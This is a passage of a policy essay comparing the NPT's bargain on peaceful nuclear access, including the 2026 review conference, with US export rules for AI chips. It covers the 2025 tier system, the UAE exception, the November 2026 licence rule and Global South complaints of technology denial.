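The evidence for the first premise is good. Mexico, Nigeria, Chile and Italy all pressed for Article IV in the 1960s. In 2017, states without nuclear weapons negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part, so the drafters had no need to please the main suppliers, but they still copied Article IV's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy into the preamble. Futter and Samuel (2023) argue in *Accommodating Nutopia* that without this language the treaty would have struggled to find the fifty members it needed to enter into force. The language baffled some anti-nuclear campaigners, and in 2022 one group asked the members to delete it.

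The political theorist Columba Peoples uses "nutopia" to mean hope in nuclear energy combined with dread of nuclear weapons. Futter and Samuel find it mostly in developing countries, where governments tend to worry more about electricity and hospitals than about nuclear attack.

The 2017 treaty shows that these governments cared about the right to peaceful nuclear technology when they had to give up little to insist on it, but not how much they would have given up for it. Only about 30 countries have nuclear power. For many of the others, access means radiotherapy, crop research or the option of building a reactor later, and suppliers have seldom tried to restrict any of these.

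### What they could withhold

Any state could refuse to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 1968 only a few, such as West Germany, Japan, Italy, Sweden and India, also had a real option of building a bomb. A government with no reactor and a handful of physicists had little to give up. Its signature had some value because the superpowers wanted nearly every state to join, but as one among a hundred it could not win much in return.

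Bargaining power therefore lay mostly with countries that already had some nuclear industry, which were also the countries most able to use Article IV. The poorest states, which most needed help, were the least able to demand it. That may be one reason the article's wording on developing areas is so soft.

They had more power as a group than individually. The treaty's initial term was only 25 years, and its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it, so even a small state could withhold its support.

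### What suppliers delivered

The third premise is weaker. Article IV does not require any supplier to sell, the US Congress changed the terms of existing contracts in 1978, and the suppliers later exempted India from their main rule. A government that studied this record would have expected some help but not counted on any particular sale.

The most dependable help has come through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, experts and equipment. By Goodman's figure, the agency spent $156 million on it in 2024, an average of about $1 million for each of the roughly 150 countries and territories where it works. The total is about 3 percent of the roughly $5 billion that the UAE agreed to pay for each of its reactors. But the programme was never meant to buy power stations. Much of the money goes to health, food and farming, where a million dollars can equip a laboratory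 or train a group of cancer specialists.

Members finance the programme mainly through voluntary contributions, while most of the cost of inspections comes from the regular budget, to which they must contribute. Developing countries have complained about this difference for decades. At the NPT review conference in May 2026, Cameroon asked for "predictable and assured" funding and wanted donors to stop using their contributions to influence which projects go ahead, according to a session transcript, United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026). Britain acknowledged at the same session that a growing number of projects were waiting for money. The IAEA uses a footnote to mark these projects, which its Board has approved but nobody has yet funded.

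The programme is a real benefit but a weak reason to join the treaty, since India and Pakistan receive technical cooperation without having signed.

### Did access lead to restraint?

Political scientists have tested parts of the fourth premise with statistics, and at first sight their results contradict each other.

For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for security threats and other differences, he found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they were also involved in military disputes. Of the countries that started one, 80 percent had received civil help first. The four exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which began before such help was available.

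The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Once Atoms for Peace was under way, almost any country with a serious interest in nuclear science had signed an agreement, so nearly every later weapons programme was bound to follow one. Comparing countries with many agreements to those with few gives better evidence, but even there the absolute risk was low. If four exceptions make up 20 percent, there were only about twenty programmes, and most countries that received help never started one.

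Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) compared the IAEA's technical cooperation projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle with its other projects. Countries that received help with the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, while help with medicine or agriculture showed no such link. This is evidence against the idea that access encourages restraint, but it supports the suppliers' practice of restricting enrichment and reprocessing while sharing most other nuclear technology.

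*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found, more reassuringly, that from 1954 to 2000 countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons than countries without them. Only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan began pursuing weapons after starting a power programme, and of these, only India and Pakistan built any. Miller argues that a power programme makes a bomb easier to build, but also draws the attention of foreign intelligence services and inspectors and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, because its reactors depend on foreign fuel and parts.

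Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things, which explains much of the conflict between their findings. A country can sign a dozen cooperation agreements and end up with a research reactor and some trained chemists, which give it useful skills without making it depend much on anyone. India made the plutonium for its 1974 device in a research reactor. A country that gets a tenth of its electricity from imported reactors depends much more on its suppliers, which could punish it by cutting off the fuel.

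If Miller is right, access did restrain some governments, because they were too dependent on their supply to risk losing it. A dependent buyer may comply with controls it thinks quite unjust, so these governments' restraint is very weak evidence that they considered the controls legitimate.

Rebecca Davis Gibbons's *Supply to Deny* (2020) comes closest to testing the claim. Gibbons argues that earlier researchers asked only whether civil nuclear help spread weapons and overlooked its use as an inducement. The United States in particular used nuclear cooperation to bring states into the NPT. States with American cooperation tended to commit to the treaty sooner, which is the best statistical support for the fourth premise.

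That inducement got South Korea to ratify the treaty, but it took a threat to make it give up buying a reprocessing plant. In the mid-1970s South Korea wanted a Canadian reactor, and Canada would not complete the sale unless it ratified. South Korea did so in 1975, while running a secret weapons programme and trying to buy the reprocessing plant from France. It dropped the purchase in 1976, after the United States had put the alliance and reactor financing at risk.

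In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) studied whether joining the NPT affected states' pursuit of nuclear weapons. They used states' records of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined each one was to accept such commitments, then compared NPT members with non-members of similar inclination. Members were less likely to pursue weapons. The study does not identify the reason, which might be inspections, confidence that neighbours had also joined, or the embarrassment of being caught, none of which depends on receiving technology.

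### Why cause is hard to establish

Governments choose whether to join a treaty and whether to ask for a reactor, and their plans for nuclear weapons affect both choices. Suppose 90 of 100 governments have no interest in a bomb and 10 are determined to build one. All 90 join a treaty, and so do 3 of the 10, who intend to cheat. Then 3 of the 93 members (about 3 percent) start a weapons programme, and so do all 7 non-members. Comparing the two groups would make the treaty look very effective, even though it changed no government's plans.

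The same problem can make harmless assistance look dangerous. Suppose all 10 determined governments sign cooperation agreements because they want the skills, 40 of the other 90 sign as well, and the assistance again has no effect on who starts a weapons programme. Then 10 of the 50 recipients (20 percent) start one, and none of the 50 non-recipients do.

Researchers try to correct for this by comparing countries that resemble each other, as Fuhrmann and Lupu did. The method is only as good as the measure of resemblance, and a government's secret intentions are the hardest thing to measure. There are also only about twenty programmes to explain, so reclassifying two or three can change a result. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Mark Bell (2016) tested many proposed causes of proliferation and found that most did little to explain which states had pursued weapons.

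Nearly all of this work also uses a weapons programme or a ratification date as its outcome, and neither measures whether officials in countries such as Indonesia or Nigeria thought the controls were fair.

### Other reasons for accepting the controls

American allies had a security reason to accept the controls. A country that expects a nuclear-armed ally to defend it has less need of its own bomb. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber (2014) found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* that states with such guarantees were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Allies still make this argument. In May 2026, Belgium told the NPT conference that extended deterrence, the promise to protect allies with nuclear weapons, had helped prevent proliferation on several continents, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026).

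A security guarantee does not settle questions of fairness, however. Tannenwald's *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* describes South Korea's later dispute with the United States over enrichment and reprocessing. South Korea accepted the guarantee and did without these activities, as the United States asked, but its leaders still thought it deeply unfair that Washington allowed them in Japan, another ally.

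Superpower pressure explains why some of the same countries, and several others, accepted the controls. The Soviet Union could expect its Warsaw Pact allies to sign. Taiwan, like South Korea, gave up sensitive work in the 1970s under American pressure. Access and pressure are hard to separate in these cases, because the United States often threatened to withdraw nuclear cooperation it had already provided.

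Whether a state accepted controls depended partly on its relations with regional rivals. Argentina and Brazil stayed outside the treaty for more than twenty years, calling it discriminatory, while each watched the other's nuclear programme. They opened their plants to each other's inspectors after both became democracies and relations between them improved. Their joint agreement with the IAEA came in December 1991, a few months before suppliers made comprehensive safeguards a condition of sale, so the new condition can hardly have been the main cause. It did give both countries a commercial reason to join the treaty later. Pakistan has stayed out because India has, and no supplier ever offered it enough technology to change that.

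The last rival explanation is the promise of disarmament in Article VI, which commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. In Tannenwald's account, this promise gave states without nuclear weapons a principled reason to tolerate an unequal treaty. They thought the treaty would lead to a disarmed world, but came to see it as a way to manage the existing order for the nuclear powers. Of the four main grievances she identifies, only one is about peaceful technology, and it concerns the attempt to reinterpret the right to that technology. The other three concern security, disarmament and unequal inspections.

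The promise of disarmament has not been kept, yet states have stayed in the treaty. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) points out that, for the first time since 1972, Russia and the United States have no agreed limits on their arsenals. If states had accepted the treaty strictly in exchange for disarmament, more of them should have left by now. The same argument could be made about access to peaceful technology.

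Conservative critics of arms control conclude that neither promise matters much. They argue that governments decide about weapons on security grounds, and that states wanting the bomb use complaints about fairness as a cover. Tannenwald replies that states with no interest in a bomb regularly make the same complaints. This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but it does not prove that the complaints affect what governments do. The simplest explanation for why most countries have no bomb may be that it was expensive, of little use and never seriously considered.

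These explanations fit different groups of countries. West Germany and Japan had security guarantees, Argentina and Brazil reassured each other, and many African and Pacific states had no weapons option to give up. Access mattered most to countries that wanted a reactor, could not build one alone and had no pressing need for a bomb, and it was probably a real reason for them to join early.

### What the 1995 extension settled

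In 1995 the treaty's members could extend it by majority vote, either permanently or for one or more fixed periods. The nuclear powers lobbied hard for a permanent extension. Indonesia and several other Non-Aligned states preferred renewable 25-year periods, which would have kept their power to refuse further extensions.

Governments' demands at this point are useful evidence of their priorities. Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Kuwait and Lebanon objected to permanent extension while Israel stayed outside the treaty with a suspected arsenal. Tannenwald reports that the Arab states let the extension pass without a vote only because the conference also adopted a resolution on the Middle East. The resolution called on all states in the region to join the treaty and supported a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Other states secured principles on disarmament, including a 1996 target for a treaty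 banning nuclear tests.

The package also included access, since the principles called for preferential treatment of non-nuclear-weapon members in peaceful nuclear cooperation and for more openness about export controls. But these were general promises, and the hardest negotiations were about other things. If access had been the main reason for accepting the treaty, the excluded states would probably have fought for firmer supply commitments when they had the most leverage.

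The extension made the treaty indefinite, so its members can no longer threaten as a group to let it lapse, though each state can still withdraw on three months' notice. The same package endorsed comprehensive safeguards as a condition of new supply but left open what Article IV covers and who should write the other supply rules.

### Fifty years of review conferences

The members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. They try to agree on a final text by consensus, but in practice one determined government can block it.

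| Conference | Agreed text on the review? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament, especially a test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | |
| 1990 | No | A test ban |
| 1995 | No, though the treaty was extended | Disarmament |
| 2000 | Yes | |
| 2005 | No | Earlier disarmament promises, Iran and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Yes | |
| 2015 | No | A conference on a Middle East zone |
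| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | Iran |

Complaints about access have come up throughout but have not been the main obstacle at any of the failed conferences. They came closest at the 2005 conference, where delegations argued over Iran's enrichment and the reading of Article IV that Ford presented.

States sometimes agreed without being satisfied. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, credits the success of the 1985 review conference partly to a device for "agreeing to disagree". Shaker, the treaty's historian, presided over that conference.

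The record is biased because it shows only the disputes over which somebody was willing to make a conference fail. A developing country that resents export controls can usually tolerate a vague sentence about them. Blocking the text would gain it nothing, and it might lose wording on disarmament that it wanted more.

### The 2026 draft on peaceful uses

Delegations argued over access again when they met in New York in April and May 2026. An early draft called for removing undue constraints on peaceful uses. According to the United Nations transcript of the committee session, Canada objected that export controls were not undue constraints, and Norway argued that they "strengthen, not hinder" cooperation. China supported developing countries' calls to remove excessive or discriminatory restrictions. Britain wanted the text to reflect its view that the treaty gives no separate right to enrich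 or reprocess, while Iran argued that nothing in the treaty forbids enrichment even to 60 percent.

Cameroon made the most far-reaching proposal. Any national or multilateral measure that limits the right to peaceful use would need a justification under the treaty, and all the parties would review it periodically. The NSG's guidelines would presumably count as such a measure. By Buchanan and Keohane's test, Cameroon was trying to reform an institution it thought flawed. It wanted a say in the rules, and it supported the draft's language holding states responsible for violations committed before they withdraw from the treaty.

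On 18 May the argument narrowed to a few words in the preamble. The second revised draft repeated Article IV's formula that states must exercise the right in conformity with Articles I and II. Australia, backed by Britain and Spain, preferred "all the provisions of the Treaty", which would have added the inspection requirements. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, replied that the paragraph was the treaty's own text and that changing it would give the impression of "conditionality". Brazil, Iran and the Philippines also wanted to keep the original words. Some rich and poor countries took the same side. South Africa, Cuba and Cameroon joined Japan in wanting to restore references to Articles III and IV, and Germany agreed with Egypt on this paragraph.

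The drafts leaned towards the suppliers on export controls. An unofficial online comparison, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), gives the wording of the 13 and 17 May versions. Both described the aim of export controls as keeping peaceful trade from contributing to the spread of weapons. The later one added a sentence encouraging states to use "multilateral guidelines and understandings" when writing their own controls. This could only mean documents like those of the NSG and the Zangger Committee, though neither group appeared by name. On peaceful uses, both drafts noted growing interest in nuclear power, and the later one added language on finance and the IAEA's technical cooperation.

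The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, then cut the text from 93 operative paragraphs in the second revision to 45 in the third, by Elbahtimy's count in *One Day To Go* (2026). The final draft still included a section on peaceful uses.

### What blocked agreement in 2026

The final draft contained one paragraph in brackets, which usually means that delegations have not agreed on it. The paragraph called for compliance with safeguards and ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected plants. On 22 May Viet decided not to put the text to the conference, so no government had to block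 it formally.

Viet said there were difficulties with more than one section but called the Iran paragraph "a very important reason" for the failure. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), by a former IAEA official, treats that paragraph as the trigger and the nuclear powers' resistance to disarmament as the deeper cause. The five powers had removed or weakened much of the language on disarmament, and the Arab Group's closing complaints were about Israel, nuclear sharing within NATO and protection against nuclear attack. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) found widespread indifference to the text even among the treaty's traditional supporters. None of these accounts lists export controls or access to technology among the disputes that caused the failure.

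Access may have had something to do with the failure. The quarrel with Iran began over enrichment, which Iran defends as an Article IV right. At the closing meeting, the American delegate accused Iran of enriching to "levels with no civilian purpose", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). But the disputed sentence repeated what Iran had already promised by joining the treaty and did not mention enrichment or supply. Iran objected to being the only country named.

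## Country tiers in US export rules for AI chips

The US export rules for AI chips are not based on a treaty, so other governments have no treaty conference where they can argue over them, as governments without nuclear weapons can over nuclear controls, even if they achieve little. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the chip rules under American law and needs no other government's consent. In January 2025 it issued a regulation, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that sorted the world's countries into three tiers with different access to advanced chips. BIS never enforced it. The Trump administration dropped enforcement in May 2025 and formally removed most of the text in November 2026. The replacement rules each cover one or a few countries.

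### The three tiers

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and added other countries of concern a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence to export the most capable chips to any country, with exceptions that depended mainly on the destination.

| Tier | Countries | Terms |
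|---|---|---|
| Top | Twelve European countries (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom), plus Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and Canada | Generally no licence, once the buyer certifies that it will follow certain conditions |
| Middle | All countries not in the other two tiers, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Small orders without a licence, then licences up to a national limit, with more for approved companies |
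| Bottom | Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China | BIS presumes that it will refuse |

BIS required top-tier countries to have government measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and conditions that would encourage their firms to use AI in the common security interests of the United States and its partners. It listed the countries that met these criteria but did not explain individual choices. Poland and Portugal were in the middle tier, although both belong to NATO and the European Union.

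Ownership mattered as well as location. A company in Germany could not use the top tier's exemption if its parent was headquartered in India.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. Exporting the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have required a licence, unless the developer had published them. But BIS put no new restrictions on using American models over the internet, so a hospital in Kenya could still have paid for access to the best one. Most countries could therefore have used frontier AI without having the means to build it, much as nuclear suppliers offer reactor fuel without centrifuges.

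### A national limit, converted into chips

BIS set each middle-tier country's allocation at 790 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating in these units is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's specifications, its H200 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

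989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

Published specifications can differ slightly from the figure an exporter reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives the H200 as an example of a chip rated below 21,000, so the allocation would have covered at least about 37,600 H200s. Newer chips would have used up the allocation faster, since a chip with twice the rating counts twice as much.

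The allocation limited the stock of chips installed in a country by the end of 2027, so a chip that broke or left the country no longer counted. Buyers could also get chips in several ways other than through the allocation.

| Route | Limit in the rule's units | Approximate limit in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million a year for each buyer | 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million for the country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
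| Ordinary licences, after assurances from the government | Up to 1.58 billion for the country | 100,000 |
| Approved company, "national" status | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027, for each company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Approved company from the top tier or the United States, "universal" status | 7 percent of the company's total computing power in any one middle-tier country | Depends on the company |

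For small orders, the buyer had to certify that it was still under its yearly limit, and the exporter had to pass the certificate to BIS. The exporter also had to ship directly to the buyer rather than through a distributor. A university or hospital would rarely have needed anything more.

Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country's allocation ran out and then refuse. One large data centre could have used up a country's entire allocation. Each application had to include a firm purchase order, and BIS promised to publish how much of each allocation was left.

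A government could have raised the limit by up to 100 percent by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. Companies that wanted more chips than the allocation allowed had to apply for approved status. Applicants agreed to physical and computer security measures and disclosed their business with governments and armed forces in the bottom tier. Several US departments then reviewed each application.

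Chips bought by approved companies did not count towards the national allocation, and a country could have several such companies. A country with three could have had 960,000 H200s by 2027. The figure of 50,000 therefore limited only buyers without approval. Approved companies had their own limits, which BIS set about twelve months, or one generation of models, behind the computing power it thought developers would need for the most advanced models.

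American companies also faced limits. A company with universal status and computing power equal to a million H200s could have installed up to 70,000 of them in Brazil and 250,000 across all middle-tier countries, and would have had to keep at least half a million in the United States. It could have put more chips in Brazil than all of the country's unapproved buyers combined.

### How the tiers ended

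Exporters were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, under the new administration, BIS told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule and said it would issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the agency calling the regulation "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a "much simpler rule". In a statement quoted by the research company Kharon, BIS also said the tiers had hurt relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status", a complaint the excluded states had made themselves.

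The replacement took eighteen months. During that time the worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations, but BIS enforced only part of it. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS applied it to countries on certain US lists of security and missile concerns, and to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated. Exporters were unsure whether the requirement still covered these companies. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026).

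BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept two parts of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is an exemption for companies that make or store chips. The other is BIS's claim to jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination. This claim matters more to buyers because it lets BIS extend its controls to a new country even if the chips going there never pass through the United States.

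### Case-by-case sales to China

The first major change of 2026 made access easier for China, the country the controls had always aimed at. Since 15 January, BIS has reviewed applications to sell the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau case by case, where it previously presumed refusal. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their orders as a result
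- factories will not give up capacity they would have used for American customers' chips
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the exporter ships to American customers
- the buyer will screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users

An independent US laboratory must also test the chips before export. The presumption of denial still applies to Chinese companies' operations in other countries.

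If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to half a million to China and Macau, ten times the allocation BIS had proposed for India a year earlier. The figures are not quite comparable, because BIS presumed approval within India's allocation and does not guarantee it for China, but they show how far American policy had moved from the tiers.

### The withdrawn draft and the Emirati exception

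Press reports in March 2026 described a draft rule that would have tied large chip purchases to investment in the United States. The administration withdrew the draft. Such an arrangement is closer to a purchase than to an access bargain as defined for nuclear deals, because a buyer that invests in an American factory accepts no restriction on what it does with its chips.

The UAE got its own rule on 10 July 2026. Its government agencies, two Emirati AI companies, and certain American AI companies with their local subsidiaries can now receive advanced chips without a licence. Other companies in the UAE must still get a licence or ask BIS to approve them. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations.

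The two Emirati companies have to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. If they miss the date, they don't automatically lose access, but they have to apply to BIS to keep their status. None of the UAE's nuclear suppliers asked for a similar change of nationality. The UAE promised not to enrich uranium, but the company that runs its reactors stayed Emirati.

BIS gave several reasons for favouring the UAE. It credited the country with effective export controls and noted that an American export control officer works there. It also cited the UAE's help against Iran, including during the American military operation in 2026, and Emirati investments in the United States worth more than $1 trillion. It did not cite the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium.

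### Licences for five more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transactions.

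According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country, and earlier rules did not bar this kind of remote access.

Brazil's position shows how much depends on who owns the buyer.

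| Period | Brazilian company buying H200s | American company buying H200s for Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 tiers, never enforced | 1,700 a year without a licence, then a share of the national 50,000, or up to 320,000 by 2027 if approved | Up to 7 percent of its total computing power, if approved |
| In practice, until 18 November 2026 | No licence | No licence |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Licence | No licence, if the seller reports the transactions |

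Brazil was better off while BIS had no replacement for the 2025 tiers than under either the tiers or the present rule. The present rule could turn out harsher than the tiers would have been, depending on how readily BIS grants licences. The rule is less than three weeks old, so there is no licensing record to judge by.

### Diversion, security and American leadership

Both administrations have justified their rules mainly by the risk that chips will end up in China. In 2025 BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have also asked for records on a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule because the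 most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

A licence requirement is a sensible response to diversion. No international agency counts chips the way the IAEA counts uranium, so the best time to check a buyer is before export.

The national allocation is harder to defend on this ground. It would have stopped an honest company from buying chips once the country had reached its limit of 50,000, while a smuggler with ten front companies could have signed ten certificates and received a total of 17,000 chips a year. BIS might have caught some of this from the paperwork, but it could have collected that without an allocation.

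The exemption for American buyers has some justification, because US prosecutors can reach an American parent company at home, although its chips in a Malaysian data centre are as easy to steal as anyone else's. This does not explain why a Japanese or German owner needs a licence for the same data centre, when BIS trusted both countries enough in 2025 to put them in its top tier.

The second reason is data centre security. A thief who copies a model's weights can send them anywhere immediately, and BIS wanted large clusters of chips only in properly guarded data centres. But a security standard can apply to any data centre, regardless of its owner or location. Security alone cannot explain why, under the 2025 rule, a middle-tier company that met every security condition would still have had to stay a generation behind.

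The remaining reason for the tiers is American leadership in AI. US export law treats technological leadership as part of national security, and BIS cited the law in setting the tiers. The Trump administration had the same aim but thought the tiers would "stymie American innovation". American companies and allied governments had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* points out that the rule would have limited how much computing power some companies could install in data centre projects they already had in Malaysia, Brazil or India. The dispute in Washington was largely about whether rationing chips or selling them would keep the United States ahead.

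Preserving the American lead in AI is the reason for the export rules least likely to persuade an excluded state. Indonesia gains something when its neighbours give up nuclear weapons, even if it resents the suppliers' rules, but it is not obvious what it gains from an American lead in AI. An ally that depends on American protection might see a benefit, but most middle-tier countries are not allies.

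### The five tests

The tests used for nuclear offers give different results for the two sets of rules.

| Test | The 2025 tiers | The rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is access a right or a favour? | A favour, with approval presumed up to a limit | A favour, except that many buyers need no licence |
| Are the conditions known in advance? | Mostly, until the end of 2027 | Much less |
| Who decides? | The US government | The US government |
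| Are like states treated alike? | Within the middle tier, formally yes | Often not |
| Can the supplier withdraw at will? | Yes | Yes |

No treaty recognises a right to AI chips, so a refused buyer cannot even make the argument that developing countries make from Article IV. The presumption of approval was the closest either version came to such a right, but it bound BIS only until BIS changed the regulation.

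Advance notice was the best feature of the 2025 rule. BIS published company limits for each quarter so that industry could plan, although it gave no figures for the years after 2027. It also set out what would double a country's allocation, but described no procedure for joining the top tier. By contrast, the November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, and Brazil had no chance to meet a condition before the licence requirement began.

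Foreign governments have no vote on US export rules for AI chips. Decisions in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, need the agreement of 48 governments, and some of them, such as Brazil and South Africa, share the excluded states' complaints. US law also exempts export rules from the usual requirement to take public comments before a rule takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited comments on the Diffusion Rule and the November rule only after issuing them. Foreign governments also can't easily tell whom to lobby. BIS issued the November rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's official term for AI.

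The rules treated middle-tier countries equally but crudely. India and Iceland had the same allocation, equal to one H200 for roughly every 29,000 Indians and every eight Icelanders. A larger problem was that BIS drew the line between the top and middle tiers partly according to whose interests a country's firms would serve.

The present rules do worse on this test. BIS describes the UAE as a global logistics hub and says it has to watch for smugglers there. The same could be said of Singapore, yet chip exports to Singapore now need licences. Emirati export controls may well justify some of the difference. But BIS also listed the UAE's investment in the United States and its help in a war, which are weak evidence that chips are safe from smugglers. As with India's nuclear exemption, it is hard to tell how much the UAE's treatment reflects its conduct and how much its friendship with Washington.

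BIS withdrew the published allocations four months after issuing them. This happened to help most buyers, but a company that had designed a data centre around approved status would still have learned not to rely on a three-year schedule.

### A bargain or a ranking

BIS assigned each country to a tier, and a middle-tier country would have received its 50,000 chips without promising anything in return, so the tiers themselves were not an access bargain.

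The 2025 rule offered two access bargains. A government could get a larger allocation by protecting the chips, and a company could get a much larger limit of its own by accepting security conditions. The second offer was generous, but it was of little use to countries without a company able to build and guard a very large data centre.

Both offers also left recipients at a permanent disadvantage. BIS wrote that middle-tier users could develop any model short of the frontier, and it intended to keep them behind the frontier. The NPT is also unequal, but it commits the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The Diffusion Rule made no similar promise, and BIS set no date or condition for closing the gap.

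The UAE's arrangement is the nearest thing to an access bargain in the present rules. The UAE controls re-exports and works with American officials, and its government gets chips without a licence. Its two companies, however, have the most secure access if they stop being Emirati companies. The November rule also favours American companies, which can supply a data centre in Jakarta on easier terms than an Indonesian company can. In both cases the country gets the machines, but American companies are the most certain of being allowed to own them, so the present rules rank owners at least as much as they rank countries.

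The United States has offered Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil less than it has offered the UAE, and has threatened them with heavier penalties. BIS has warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and that the consequences could include import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls. A country that ignores smuggling could therefore have trouble selling goods to the United States as well as getting chips, so it would cooperate partly because of the threat. BIS's summary of the rule lists these penalties but no reward for cooperation, so Malaysia, for example, may avoid punishment by cracking down on smugglers but has no promise of easier access to chips.

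## Complaints of technology denial from the Global South

Technology denial is the complaint that export controls withhold technology a country needs for its development, whatever security purpose the supplier gives. Governments in the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, often make this complaint, though they do not always mean the same thing by it. Developing countries have made it about nuclear export controls since the 1970s, and later about controls on rockets, chemicals and computers. The five countries that now need American licences for AI chips can make it too, although they have no treaty to cite against the licence requirement.

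### Four complaints under one name

| Complaint | Example | Would more access settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a promised right | A treaty member says Article IV entitles it to equipment that no supplier will sell | Partly. Deliveries end the shortage, but the dispute continues if the supplier calls them a favour |
| Unequal treatment of like states | A country that opened all its nuclear plants to inspectors sees India buy reactors without doing so | Only if it closes the gap. Stricter terms for the favoured state would also close it |
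| Exclusion from rule-making | Indonesia buys under suppliers' guidelines that it had no part in writing | No |
| Harm to development | A university or an industry goes without a machine it needs | Yes, and renting the machine may be enough |

Complaints about technology denial can be about access to technology or about influence over the rules, and resolving one does not resolve the other. If the United States shipped 100,000 AI chips to Indonesia, Indonesian researchers would be better off, but Indonesia would have no more say over the next export rule. Nor would a seat on a rule-making body give those researchers any chips. Suppliers tend to answer every complaint with sales figures, which are a good response to concerns about development but don't address who makes the rules.

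The complaint that countries have lost a right is the hardest one to apply to chips, because nobody promised them access to chips. Some governments have tried to secure such a promise through the UN General Assembly.

### From reactors to technology in general

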